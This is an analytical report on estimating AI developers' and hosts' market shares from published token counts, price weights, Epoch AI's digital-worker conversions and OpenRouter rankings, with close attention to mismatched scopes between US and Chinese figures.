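A price cut alone moves the revenue lead from one host to the other, even though both do the same work as before. The Sol host performs more arithmetic only if Sol has more than ten times Luna's active parameters, and it completes more tasks only if Luna needs more than ten times as many tokens per task as Sol. If Luna needs less than ten times as many, the Luna host finishes more tasks while earning less than half of the revenue.

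The price gap grows much larger if the hosts also have different kinds of customers. Suppose the Luna host serves coding agents with the token mix Smékal measured and charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input. Its average price is then about 6 cents per million tokens. If the Sol host serves a chatbot that reads three fresh tokens for each one it writes, its average price is $11.25 per million. The Luna host still processes ten times as many tokens, but its share by price falls to about 5%.

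### Price per token and price per completed task

If every provider's prices fell at the same rate, their shares would not change. Price weights distort the shares when the capability a dollar buys changes faster for some models than for others. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses listed prices for 3,208 models and 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast that capability changes for the market as a whole.

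Zhu first combined the benchmark scores into one capability estimate per model, θ. He then fitted a regression in which the price *p* of a model's listing *e* in month *t* depends on its capability and on the month:

$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability, and the month-to-month changes in δ show how price changes at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. An index that followed the price of each existing model fell by only 7% a year. Developers seldom cut the prices of models already on sale, but they priced new models close to the models they surpassed.

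The size of the fall depends heavily on the benchmarks. Zhu found that results on six of the ten benchmarks linking older models to newer ones suggested some models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated fall to about 29% a year using the same method, with an interval that included no fall.

This suggests that price weights overstate the shares of providers whose customers still use old models. A token from last year's model may cost as much as one from its successor while doing less work. Analysts could correct for this with capability scores, but the weights would then depend on the distances between models' scores. Zhu's test with the six benchmarks shows that two sets of scores can rank models in the same order and still differ widely in those distances.

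Zhu's results per completed task are much weaker. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that the buyer's price per task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew that result in the November revision. He had token counts only from July and August 2026 and had applied them to every earlier month, so two thirds of his observations relied on later measurements. In the revised analysis, every interval for the price per task includes both a rise and a fall.

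Other work finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen very quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a September 2026 report that puts the fall at 13-fold a year since 2023. Both estimates track the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu's index averages over all the models on sale, including many that few careful buyers would choose. His data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so he could not use them to test Epoch AI's estimate.

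### Converting tokens into workers

Some researchers convert tokens into human-equivalent workers, which are easier to picture. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on tasks its models could already do. Epoch divided the number of tokens GPT-5 could process in a day by the number a person would need for a day's work.

Epoch AI worked out the tokens in two ways:

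- **From hardware:** OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that came to between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens.
- **From usage:** ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for customers who reached the models through their own software, that came to 20 trillion.

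Combining the two gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI started from an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of about 80 million workers. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. GPT-5 would then need 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day of work, and the estimate drops to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers.

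Epoch AI's combined median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Uncertainty about how many AI tokens equal a day's human work contributes most to that range. Those estimates differ by a factor of 33, from 240,000 tokens to 8 million, while the hardware estimate of GPT-5's daily tokens varies by a factor of ten. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the human brain's, without using tokens, gives only about 100,000 workers.

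Converting tokens to digital workers at the same rate for every provider gives the same shares as raw tokens, because the rate cancels out. Counting digital workers is better than counting tokens only if each model has its own rate, based on how many tokens it needs for a common set of tasks. The METR figures provide a rough rate for GPT-5 on software, but comparing providers would need similar figures for every major model and for other kinds of work.

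Forecasts of future AI workforces also depend on what counts as a worker. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 50 million people thinking at any moment. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, the same copies would count as about 240 million workers, mainly because they run day and night. Epoch AI has since estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once if they used the most advanced models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. A provider could therefore run many times more agents by switching to a smaller model.

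## Collecting and reconciling the token counts that companies publish

Technology companies announce token counts at product launches and in calls with investors, usually as one large number per minute, day or month. Multiplying a per-minute rate by 1,440, or dividing a monthly total by 30, gives tokens per day. The per-minute conversion overstates the daily total if the company quoted its busiest minute rather than its average. Finding out what each number includes is harder than converting it.

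### What each company counts

Google publishes two series of token counts. The larger one covers tokens processed "across our surfaces", meaning all its products, including the AI summaries in Search. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) puts the monthly total at 9.7 trillion in 2024, roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The newsletter Interconnects (2025) notes that the series includes images, audio and video as well as text.

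Google's smaller series covers only its API, which customers' software uses to send requests to Google's models. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. It reported more than 10 billion in its *Q4 earnings call* and more than 16 billion in its *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026). Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure of nearly 32 billion on 28 October 2026. The series covers only Google's own models, so it excludes Claude, which Google also resells. In May 2026 the API accounted for about a quarter of Google's total, so most of Google's tokens came from its own products.

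OpenAI (2025) announced at a developer conference that its API platform was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, dates the announcement to 6 October and notes that the figure in 2023 was 200 million. By 31 March 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 15 billion tokens a minute. These figures exclude ChatGPT, which had over 900 million weekly users by then.

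It is unclear whether the published counts include use by OpenAI's own staff. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* puts the average researcher's use at around $600 a day, which is about 600 million tokens at the average market price that September. A thousand such researchers would use 0.6 trillion tokens a day, about 3% of the API's traffic in March. Figures for individuals are less reliable. The American Bazaar quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company's heaviest user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, a sixth of the 603 billion that Thompson lists for one employee.

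Microsoft's figures are for a host, because its Foundry service runs models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, including open-weight ones. Interconnects quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying in spring 2025 that the company had processed over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, half of them in the last month. A year later, instead of a total, Microsoft (2026) reported that over 300 customers were each on track to process more than a trillion tokens that year.

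That establishes a minimum of 300 trillion tokens a year, half of what Microsoft would process in a year at the rate of its record month in 2025. Google's figures show that such a minimum can be far below the actual total. Over 375 of its cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026, for a minimum of 375 trillion, but at 7 billion tokens a minute, its API would handle about 3,700 trillion in a year. By July 2026, the number of Microsoft customers using tokens at a rate of a trillion a year had quadrupled in twelve months, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. This growth cannot improve the estimate without the starting number of customers.

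ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, counts all use of its Doubao models. 李 (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, reported for the newspaper National Business Daily that daily use had grown from 120 billion tokens in May 2024 to over 180 trillion by 23 June 2026. The newspaper had reported 120 trillion on 2 April. The count presumably covers ByteDance's own apps and customers of its cloud business, Volcano Engine, but not other developers' models.

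The Alibaba figure in the table below is the size of a single sale. During a shopping festival in November 2026, the company sold 100,000 monthly memberships of its QwenWork office tool in half an hour. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) equates these memberships to about 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million per member. Members may not use their full allowance, and the sale doesn't show how many tokens Alibaba's models process in total.

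The last row is a national figure from China's National Data Administration. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) reports it as the country's daily "token calls".

| Organisation | Date | Published figure | Tokens per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 trillion | All products |
| Google | May 2026 | Over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 trillion | All products |
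| Google | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | 10 trillion | Own models, API only |
| Google | Early 2026 | Over 10 billion a minute | 14 trillion | Own models, API only |
| Google | April 2026 | Over 16 billion a minute | 23 trillion | Own models, API only |
| Google | May 2026 | About 19 billion a minute | 27 trillion | Own models, API only |
| Google | October 2026 | Nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 trillion | Own models, API only |
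| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | 8.6 trillion | API only |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | Over 15 billion a minute | 22 trillion | API only |
| Microsoft | Spring 2025 | 50 trillion in one month | 1.7 trillion | Hosted models, including other developers' |
| Microsoft | Spring 2026 | Over 300 customers at 1 trillion a year each | At least 0.8 trillion | Large customers of hosted models |
| ByteDance | April 2026 | 120 trillion a day | 120 trillion | Doubao models |
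| ByteDance | June 2026 | Over 180 trillion a day | 180 trillion | Doubao models |
| Alibaba | November 2026 | 2 trillion in monthly memberships | 0.07 trillion | One sale of one product |
| National Data Administration | March 2026 | Over 140 trillion a day | 140 trillion | China |

### Google and OpenAI in October 2025

In October 2025, Google published an API figure of 7 billion tokens a minute, about 1.2 times the 6 billion OpenAI published for its API that month. Google also announced a total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, or about 30 billion a minute, which is five times OpenAI's API figure.

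Only the ratio of 1.2 compares the same kind of usage, because both API figures measure what outside customers send to each company's models through their own software. The 1.3 quadrillion also includes Search and Google's other products, while the OpenAI figure leaves out ChatGPT. The dates also differ. Thompson quotes Pichai as saying that Google had reached 1.3 quadrillion "this summer", up from the 980 trillion it announced in July, so Google's October total was probably higher.

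To compare OpenAI and Google across all their products, an analyst would have to estimate ChatGPT's tokens. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's digital workforce, from the same month, implies 16 trillion a day for ChatGPT. Adding the API's 8.6 trillion gives OpenAI about 25 trillion a day, against Google's 43 trillion, for a ratio of 1.8. Epoch AI had allowed only 4 trillion for the API, less than half of what OpenAI reported. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's tokens based on its hardware has too wide a range to show which company processed more.

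Even the 1.2 may not reflect a real lead for Google, because OpenAI's 6 billion may exclude Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. If so, adding the 50 trillion tokens that Microsoft processed in its record month that spring would bring OpenAI's models to about 7.2 billion a minute, slightly more than Google's. Some of Microsoft's tokens came from other developers' models, but its volume had probably grown by October. The API figures were similarly close the following spring, when OpenAI reported more than 15 billion in March and Google more than 16 billion in April.

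### Signs of a bad comparison

The same problems appear in many published comparisons, and an analyst can often spot them from the wording of the announcements.

- The figures come from different months. Google's 32 billion a minute in October 2026 is 2.1 times the 15 billion that OpenAI reported in March. But OpenAI's API traffic had grown 2.5-fold in the previous six months. At that pace it would have reached 45 billion by late October, and Google's ratio to it would be 0.7.
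- One figure covers more products than the other. ByteDance's 180 trillion a day looks huge beside the 27 trillion that Google's API handled in May 2026, but Google's all-product total was 107 trillion.
- One company counts the tokens its models write, and the other counts everything they read and write. Interconnects compared Altman's statement from February 2024 that OpenAI "generates about 100 billion words per day", or about 4 trillion tokens a month, with the 9.7 trillion tokens that Google processed in April 2024. It concluded that OpenAI's volume was about half of Google's. If OpenAI's models read three tokens for each one they wrote, the ratio Thompson assumes for chatbots, they processed 16 trillion a month, well above Google's figure.
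- The total counts the same tokens under both host and developer. Adding Microsoft's tokens to those of OpenAI and Anthropic would do this, and so would adding ByteDance's tokens to a Chinese national total. If nobody knows how far two counts overlap, the combined total is at least the larger count and at most their sum.
- A growth rate has no starting figure. Tencent said that its Hunyuan 3 model had 68 times more token calls than Hunyuan 2 in its first week, according to TechNode, but this says nothing about Tencent's share unless one knows how much people used Hunyuan 2.

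### The claim that China has overtaken the United States

etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) reports that Chinese models on OpenRouter's ranking list processed 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones in the last full week of November 2026. The American models on the list processed only 2 trillion tokens a day, whereas Google's API alone had been handling 46 trillion a day a month earlier.

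The official Chinese figures cover much more, but they disagree with each other. In October 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) put the country's daily use in June at about 500 trillion tokens, nearly four times the previous December's level, according to IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026). CCID, another research institute under the same ministry, put the June figure at over 175 trillion, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026). ByteDance alone claimed a higher figure than CCID's national total.

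| National count | Tokens per day | Doubao's tokens as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| National Data Administration, March 2026 | Over 140 trillion | 86% |
| CCID, June 2026 | Over 175 trillion | 103% |
| CAICT, June 2026 | About 500 trillion | 36% |

(The first row uses Doubao's figure from 2 April.) If the National Data Administration's March figure and CAICT's June figure measured the same thing, all Chinese models other than Doubao would have gone from about 20 trillion tokens a day to 320 trillion in three months, a 16-fold rise, while Doubao grew by half. It is much more likely that the two organisations count different things. CAICT's fourfold rise since December implies a starting level of about 125 trillion. Steady growth from there would have brought its count to about 250 trillion in March, when the National Data Administration reported 140 trillion.

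Video might account for much of the disagreement between CAICT's and CCID's totals. The short-drama company Zhongwen Zaixian claimed that short dramas and videos take 55% of the tokens used in China and software development only 15%. A spokesman for Doubao called the claim unreliable and said that ByteDance uses only about 10% of its computing power to train and run video models, according to am730's *豆包反駁「中國逾半AI算力造爽劇」輿論 指出說法不實*. Both figures could be right, because the 10% is a share of one company's computing power and the 55% is a share of the whole country's tokens. If the 55% were right and CAICT counted video while CCID did not, removing video from CAICT's figure would reduce it to 225 trillion, fairly close to CCID's. None of the reports of these totals explains how the compilers treat video.

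In July, China's statistics bureau (国家统计局, 2026) said daily use had reached "several hundred trillion" tokens, which fits CAICT's figure better. Yet a government-backed blue book released that November still gave the 140 trillion figure from March, according to Global Times. Until someone publishes the definitions, the 500 trillion figure is best read as an estimate of unknown scope.

The figures for 2025 also differ in scope. GMT Eight's *Explosive Token Growth Signals New Stage for China’s AI* (2026) cites an official survey that put China's total for the year at about 21,100 trillion tokens. The Securities Times (证券时报) article *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) gives 1,944 trillion for use on China's public clouds and attributes 49.5% of it to Volcano Engine. The cloud count therefore covers about 9% of the national total. By the coverage formula, Volcano Engine's share of all Chinese use could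 be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

The United States has no equivalent national figure, so claims that China has overtaken it usually rely on a partial American total. Google's 107 trillion tokens a day and the 22 trillion from OpenAI's API add up to 129 trillion, just below China's 140 trillion. But the Google figure is from May, and its growth since the previous summer suggests about 86 trillion in March, which would put the American total about 32 trillion below China's. That total excludes ChatGPT, which under Epoch AI's assumptions would make up the difference by itself if its tokens had doubled since October. It also excludes Claude, Meta's models and all open-weight models that American companies run themselves. American developers were therefore probably still processing more tokens in March than the entire Chinese count.

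If CAICT's June figure of 500 trillion tokens a day is right, it is almost four times what Google and OpenAI had published. Unpublished American tokens would have to exceed 370 trillion a day for the American total to be larger. They might, but nobody has published enough to show it.

CAICT's estimate also covers only consumption within China, while American developers' totals include their customers worldwide. Google's AI summaries in Search have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026), several times the population of the United States. People in China could well use more AI than people in America even if American companies run more of it worldwide. Who runs the models is what matters for the question of a local takeoff, so calculating China's share from its consumption would require subtracting any use of foreign models there and adding the use of Chinese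 models abroad.

### Putting a range on a share when firms are silent

Suppose that firm *i* processes $T_i$ tokens, its rivals have published a total of *P*, and the unpublished remainder lies somewhere between $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$. The firm's share then satisfies

$$\frac{T_i}{T_i + P + U_{\max}} \;\le\; s_i \;\le\; \frac{T_i}{T_i + P + U_{\min}}$$

This version doesn't require a known total, as the coverage formula does. Whoever makes the estimate only has to state limits on the missing part.

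Altman's public estimate of average token use does not give a usable world total. He said in mid-2026 that 100,000 tokens a month was "about the per capita average in the world", which comes to 830 trillion a month for 8.3 billion people. Google alone had just reported 3,200 trillion a month, so Altman was either using an old figure or counting something much narrower.

The calculation below instead estimates a range for ByteDance's share in mid-2026. The low column uses only published or reported token counts. OpenAI's figure covers only its API, and Anthropic's is the unconfirmed 2 trillion tokens a day that Meta's staff used in April. Other Chinese models are counted as zero because CCID's total leaves no tokens for them. In the high column, they get the difference between CAICT's 500 trillion and Doubao's 180 trillion. The other high figures are deliberately generous assumptions.

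| Trillions of tokens per day, mid-2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 180 | 180 |
| Google | 107 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 22 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 300 |
| Other models run in China | 0 | 320 |
| Everything else, including self-hosted models elsewhere | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 311 | 1,257 |
| ByteDance's share | 58% | 14% |

ByteDance's share is therefore between 14% and 58%, and Google's, by the same method, is between 9% and 34%. The upper ends are much more sensitive to the assumptions than the lower ends. Adding only 49 trillion tokens a day to the low total would bring ByteDance's share below half, and ChatGPT and Claude could easily account for that many between them. Doubling the allowance for self-hosted models to 400 trillion would lower ByteDance's minimum only from 14% to 12%.

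Token counts are almost useless for estimating Anthropic's share. It could be as low as 0.2%, if Anthropic processes 2 trillion tokens and every other provider is at its high figure, or as high as 49%, if Anthropic processes 300 trillion and every other provider is at its low figure.

Revenue can narrow this, because dividing a company's sales by its average price gives a rough token count. ITPro cites an index that put the average price at over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 and 99 cents on 5 September. To match ByteDance's 180 trillion tokens a day, Anthropic would have needed sales of about $131 billion a year at the June price, or $65 billion at the September price. At the 68 cents that Ramp found American businesses paying, it would have needed about $45 billion.

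## Reading token shares on OpenRouter and similar platforms

Companies that announce token totals seldom count the same tokens, but OpenRouter counts competing developers' tokens in the same way and on the same days. OpenRouter gives software access to hundreds of models through a single account. A program sends OpenRouter a request and the name of a model, and OpenRouter passes the request to a host that runs the model and returns the answer. When several hosts run the same model, the customer can choose one or let OpenRouter choose by price and speed. In late 2025, OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee on the credits customers bought.

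OpenRouter records the model, host, time and number of tokens read and written for each request. It publishes daily totals for each model, along with the model's main hosts and heaviest users, and sorts a sample of requests by task. No other public source gives this much detail about developers that compete with one another. But the totals omit traffic on developers' own APIs and requests that customers keep private, according to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026).

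### Changing leaders in 2025

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had records of billions of requests but not their text, so to find out what people were asking for, they used an automatic classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of requests. They totalled the tokens by week and grouped the models by where their developers were based and whether the weights were public.

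Closed models from outside China averaged 70% of weekly tokens, open-weight models from outside China 13.7%, and Chinese open-weight models 13.0%. The Chinese open-weight share had been as low as 1.2% in late 2024 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues thought open-weight models as a whole had settled at roughly 30%. By late 2025, no single model had more than a quarter of the open-weight tokens.

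The ranking of developers must cover only open-weight models, because its ten developers add up to only 33.8 trillion tokens and Anthropic is missing. It puts DeepSeek first with 14.37 trillion tokens, followed by Alibaba's Qwen with 5.59 trillion and Meta with 3.96 trillion. DeepSeek's share is easy to misread, because it had about 43% of the tokens in the ranking but only about 14% of the full 100 trillion.

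Closed models led the platform overall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenRouter's published figures, collected from its website and archived copies, with a complete daily series from January 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early that year. Google overtook it and reached just above 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a coding model in late August. The largest developer held between 25% and 50% throughout, and the second largest between 15% and 30%, so concentration was fairly stable even though the leader kept changing. Individual models were replaced even faster. The ten most-used models of December 2025, none of which had existed in February, accounted for about 60% of the tokens.

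Demirer and colleagues also calculated the HHI for each kind of task. It was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, but much lower for all tasks together. A developer can therefore dominate one kind of task without having a large overall share.

The two studies report different shares for open-weight models, even though they describe the same platform. Aubakirova and colleagues report that the open-weight share rose to about a third by late 2025. Demirer and colleagues report that it rose to 45% in August and fell to 25% by December, although they write in their introduction that it was consistently below 30%. Demirer and colleagues removed free requests from some of their calculations, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

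New models did not always take customers from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other developers' models hardly changed. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly with no visible drop in use of other popular models. These comparisons cover only about 20 days on either side of a release, so they would miss slower switching.

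Demirer and colleagues also studied each customer's usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. The proportion of firms using only one model in a given month fell from over 75% to slightly more than half, but most firms that used several still put over 90% of their tokens through one of them. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier analysis that the joint paper replaced, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. If OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than Azure's, shares on OpenRouter will change faster than shares in the wider market.

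A platform's shares also partly reflect which models it sells. Azure's customers had less to choose from than OpenRouter's, and OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure in that period. OpenAI therefore dominated there while Anthropic and Google led on OpenRouter.

### The shift to Chinese models

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens in the week ended 24 November 2025, when only one of the nine most-used models was Chinese. Sinolytics, a consultancy specialising in China, says Chinese models overtook American ones in February 2026. Gülen (2026) reported a Chinese majority that month in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*.

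American models must have retaken the lead for at least one week in April. GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) reported in early April that Chinese models had been ahead for five weeks in a row, but the run of 30 consecutive weeks that Yicai Global counts up to 22 November began only in the week ended 3 May.

Low prices helped. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates for the research firm Sacra that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, the most-used model in November, cost an average of less than one cent per million input tokens after discounts for cached text, according to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*. In the last full week of November it processed 100 trillion tokens, or 40% of the platform's total, so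 the equilibrium that Aubakirova and colleagues described had lasted only a few months.

### Nine models out of hundreds

OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ended 22 November 2026. Yicai Global gives 111.16 trillion for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones, but these totals cover only the nine models that OpenRouter lists by name in its main chart. The chart groups all other models as "Others", which account for the remaining 79.63 trillion tokens, or 38%. Models from countries other than China and the US are unlikely to account for that much.

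The published figures for individual models confirm this. *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026) lists the six Chinese models among the nine. With Yicai Global's rounded figure of 65 trillion for the first, they add up exactly to the supposed national total:

$$65 + 15.4 + 12.2 + 10.2 + 4.29 + 4.07 = 111.16$$

The American share of all tokens is smallest if none of the remaining 79.63 trillion came from American models, and largest if all of it did:

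$$\frac{19.21}{210} = 9.1\% \qquad\qquad \frac{19.21 + 79.63}{210} = 47.1\%$$

By the same method, the Chinese share lies between 52.9% and 90.9%. The table shows the same calculation for other weeks of 2026. The September figures come from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the October figures from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and the figures for the last week from etnet.

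| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Listed Chinese models | Listed American models | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March–5 April | 27 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 11–52% | 48–89% |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 17–52% | 48–83% |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 11–50% | 50–89% |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 9–47% | 53–91% |
| 23–29 November | 252 | 165.94 | 13.94 | 6–34% | 66–94% |

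These figures prove a Chinese lead only from October onwards. In the April and September weeks, American models could have processed more tokens than Chinese ones if nearly all the unlisted models were American. That is unlikely, but the possibility means that the 30-week run is certain only for a handful of popular models.

The cut-off at nine also creates false trends. The American total for the last week of November covers only OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with 7.39 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 6.55 trillion. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was included a week earlier but dropped out when it fell to tenth place, with 4.33 trillion. etnet reported a 27% fall in American usage. If the same three models are counted in both weeks, the fall is only 5%, and the Chinese lead in the last week is 9.1 times instead of 11.9 times.

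Some published shares leave unlisted models out of the total. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* gives Chinese models 89% of tokens in the third week of November, but counts only the top ten models. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) tracks developers' shares over a year within the top nine. This method makes a developer with one very popular model look much larger than a developer whose customers are spread over ten models. OpenRouter also ranks the free and paid versions of a model separately, which makes the problem worse.

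### Requests, free models and false names

Request shares give some idea of what the unlisted models are. OpenRouter publishes each large developer's share of text requests, counting all of that developer's models. In the week beginning 19 October, DeepSeek had 26.5%, OpenAI 18.5%, Z.ai 10.7% and Anthropic 5.5%. The second-largest share, 20.1%, most likely belonged to Google. If so, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 44.1% of requests, against 45.7% for the five largest Chinese developers. Over nearly the same seven days, the Chinese models among the top nine processed 4.1 times as many tokens as the American models among them.

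Part of that difference comes from request length. A coding agent may use 100,000 tokens in one request, while a program that labels emails uses a few hundred. But no Google model was among the ten most used that week, even though Google probably handled a fifth of all requests. Google's tokens must be among the unlisted ones, so the true American share must be above the minimum in the table.

Vantage's estimates for individual hosts support this. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Nvidia and the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft together ran about 27% of OpenRouter's tokens. Two weeks later, the American models in the top nine had only 17% of the total. The 27% is a rough guide to American models' share, because the cloud companies also run some Chinese models and other hosts run some American ones.

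Free models also complicate token shares. Vantage estimates that hosts with no billings ran 28% of the tokens that day. Sinolytics attributes a jump of about 150% in one week's token volume to free offers from Tencent and Nvidia. In late October, the free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash grew more than tenfold in a week, to 12.6 trillion tokens. By the week ended 22 November, M3.1 Flash was down to 4.29 trillion. Free use is real work and belongs in the total, but a share that depends on a free offer may disappear when the offer ends.

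Some of the free tokens come from models whose developers are unknown. Companies sometimes test a model on OpenRouter under a false name before releasing it. "Optimus Alpha", for example, turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Such models processed 4 trillion tokens on 26 August, or 22% of the day's total. In the thirty days to late October, one of them, "Space Bunny Alpha", was the third most-used model on the platform. Until its developer comes forward, analysts cannot credit its tokens to any company or country.

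### Dollars and hosts

Weighting the same tokens by price reverses much of the ranking. Vantage estimates that customers spent about $17 million on 18.4 trillion tokens on 26 August. The table combines Anthropic's own service with Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic also runs. It also combines what appear to be Google's two services.

| Host, 26 August 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of estimated dollars |
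|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Anthropic | 2.4% | 18.1% |
| Google | 9.8% | 15.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Xiaomi | 8.7% | 1.7% |
| Tencent | 5.6% | 1.3% |
| Nvidia | 5.3% | 0% |
| Models under false names | 21.7% | 0% |
| All other hosts | 33.4% | 32.0% |

Anthropic collected about $7.08 per million tokens and Xiaomi about 18 cents. Xiaomi ran nearly four times as many tokens as Anthropic but earned less than a tenth as much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together took about 53% of the estimated dollars but ran about 19% of the tokens. Accurate figures could therefore support a report that American developers were behind on OpenRouter, if it counted tokens, or ahead, if it counted dollars.

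Expensive models also have larger shares in OpenRouter's own spending data. Running programs accounts for more spending than any other task, at 16.2% of the total. *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the spending on that task, while the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%.

Vantage's dollar totals may be too high. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's own annualized revenue was $140 million in July and growing by 29% a month. If all of it came from the 5.5% fee, customers would have been spending about $9 million a day by August, roughly half of Vantage's figure. Large customers may pay a lower fee, which would narrow the gap. If Vantage overestimated every host's prices by the same proportion, the shares would still be right. But if it missed some discounts for cached text, it overstated the shares of hosts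 that mostly serve coding agents.

Counting by developer instead of host makes a large difference for DeepSeek. Three versions of its models processed 23.8 trillion tokens in the week to 15 September, or 3.4 trillion a day. DeepSeek itself had been running about 0.9 trillion a day in late August, so other hosts probably ran about three quarters of the September total. By late November, over 40 hosts offered its most popular model, and its two listed models accounted for 45% of all tokens on OpenRouter. If DeepSeek still ran about a quarter of those tokens, its share would be about 12% under the rule that credits whoever can withdraw the work.

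OpenRouter itself also affects each host's share. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts offering the same open-weight model on the same day and found that a 10% higher price went with about 11% fewer tokens. They warned that some of this price sensitivity may come from OpenRouter's routing software, which tends to send requests to cheaper hosts when customers don't choose one. A host's share on OpenRouter may therefore be a poor guide to how well it does with customers who come to it directly.

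### How much of the market OpenRouter sees

OpenRouter's coverage has grown quickly. Its weekly totals imply that it was processing 25 to 28 trillion tokens a day around the end of October 2026, when Google's API was handling 46 trillion. OpenRouter was thus more than half the size of Google's API. A year earlier, it had processed about 1 trillion a day, a tenth of what went through Google's API. (These are comparisons of size, not shares, because Google's figure includes requests that reach it through OpenRouter.)

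In late 2025, OpenRouter handled at most 1.5% of the world's tokens. It processed 1 trillion tokens a day, while Google's total for all its products and the estimate for OpenAI together came to 68 trillion. People sometimes claim that OpenRouter handles 1 to 2% of the market, which was about right at that time, if slightly high.

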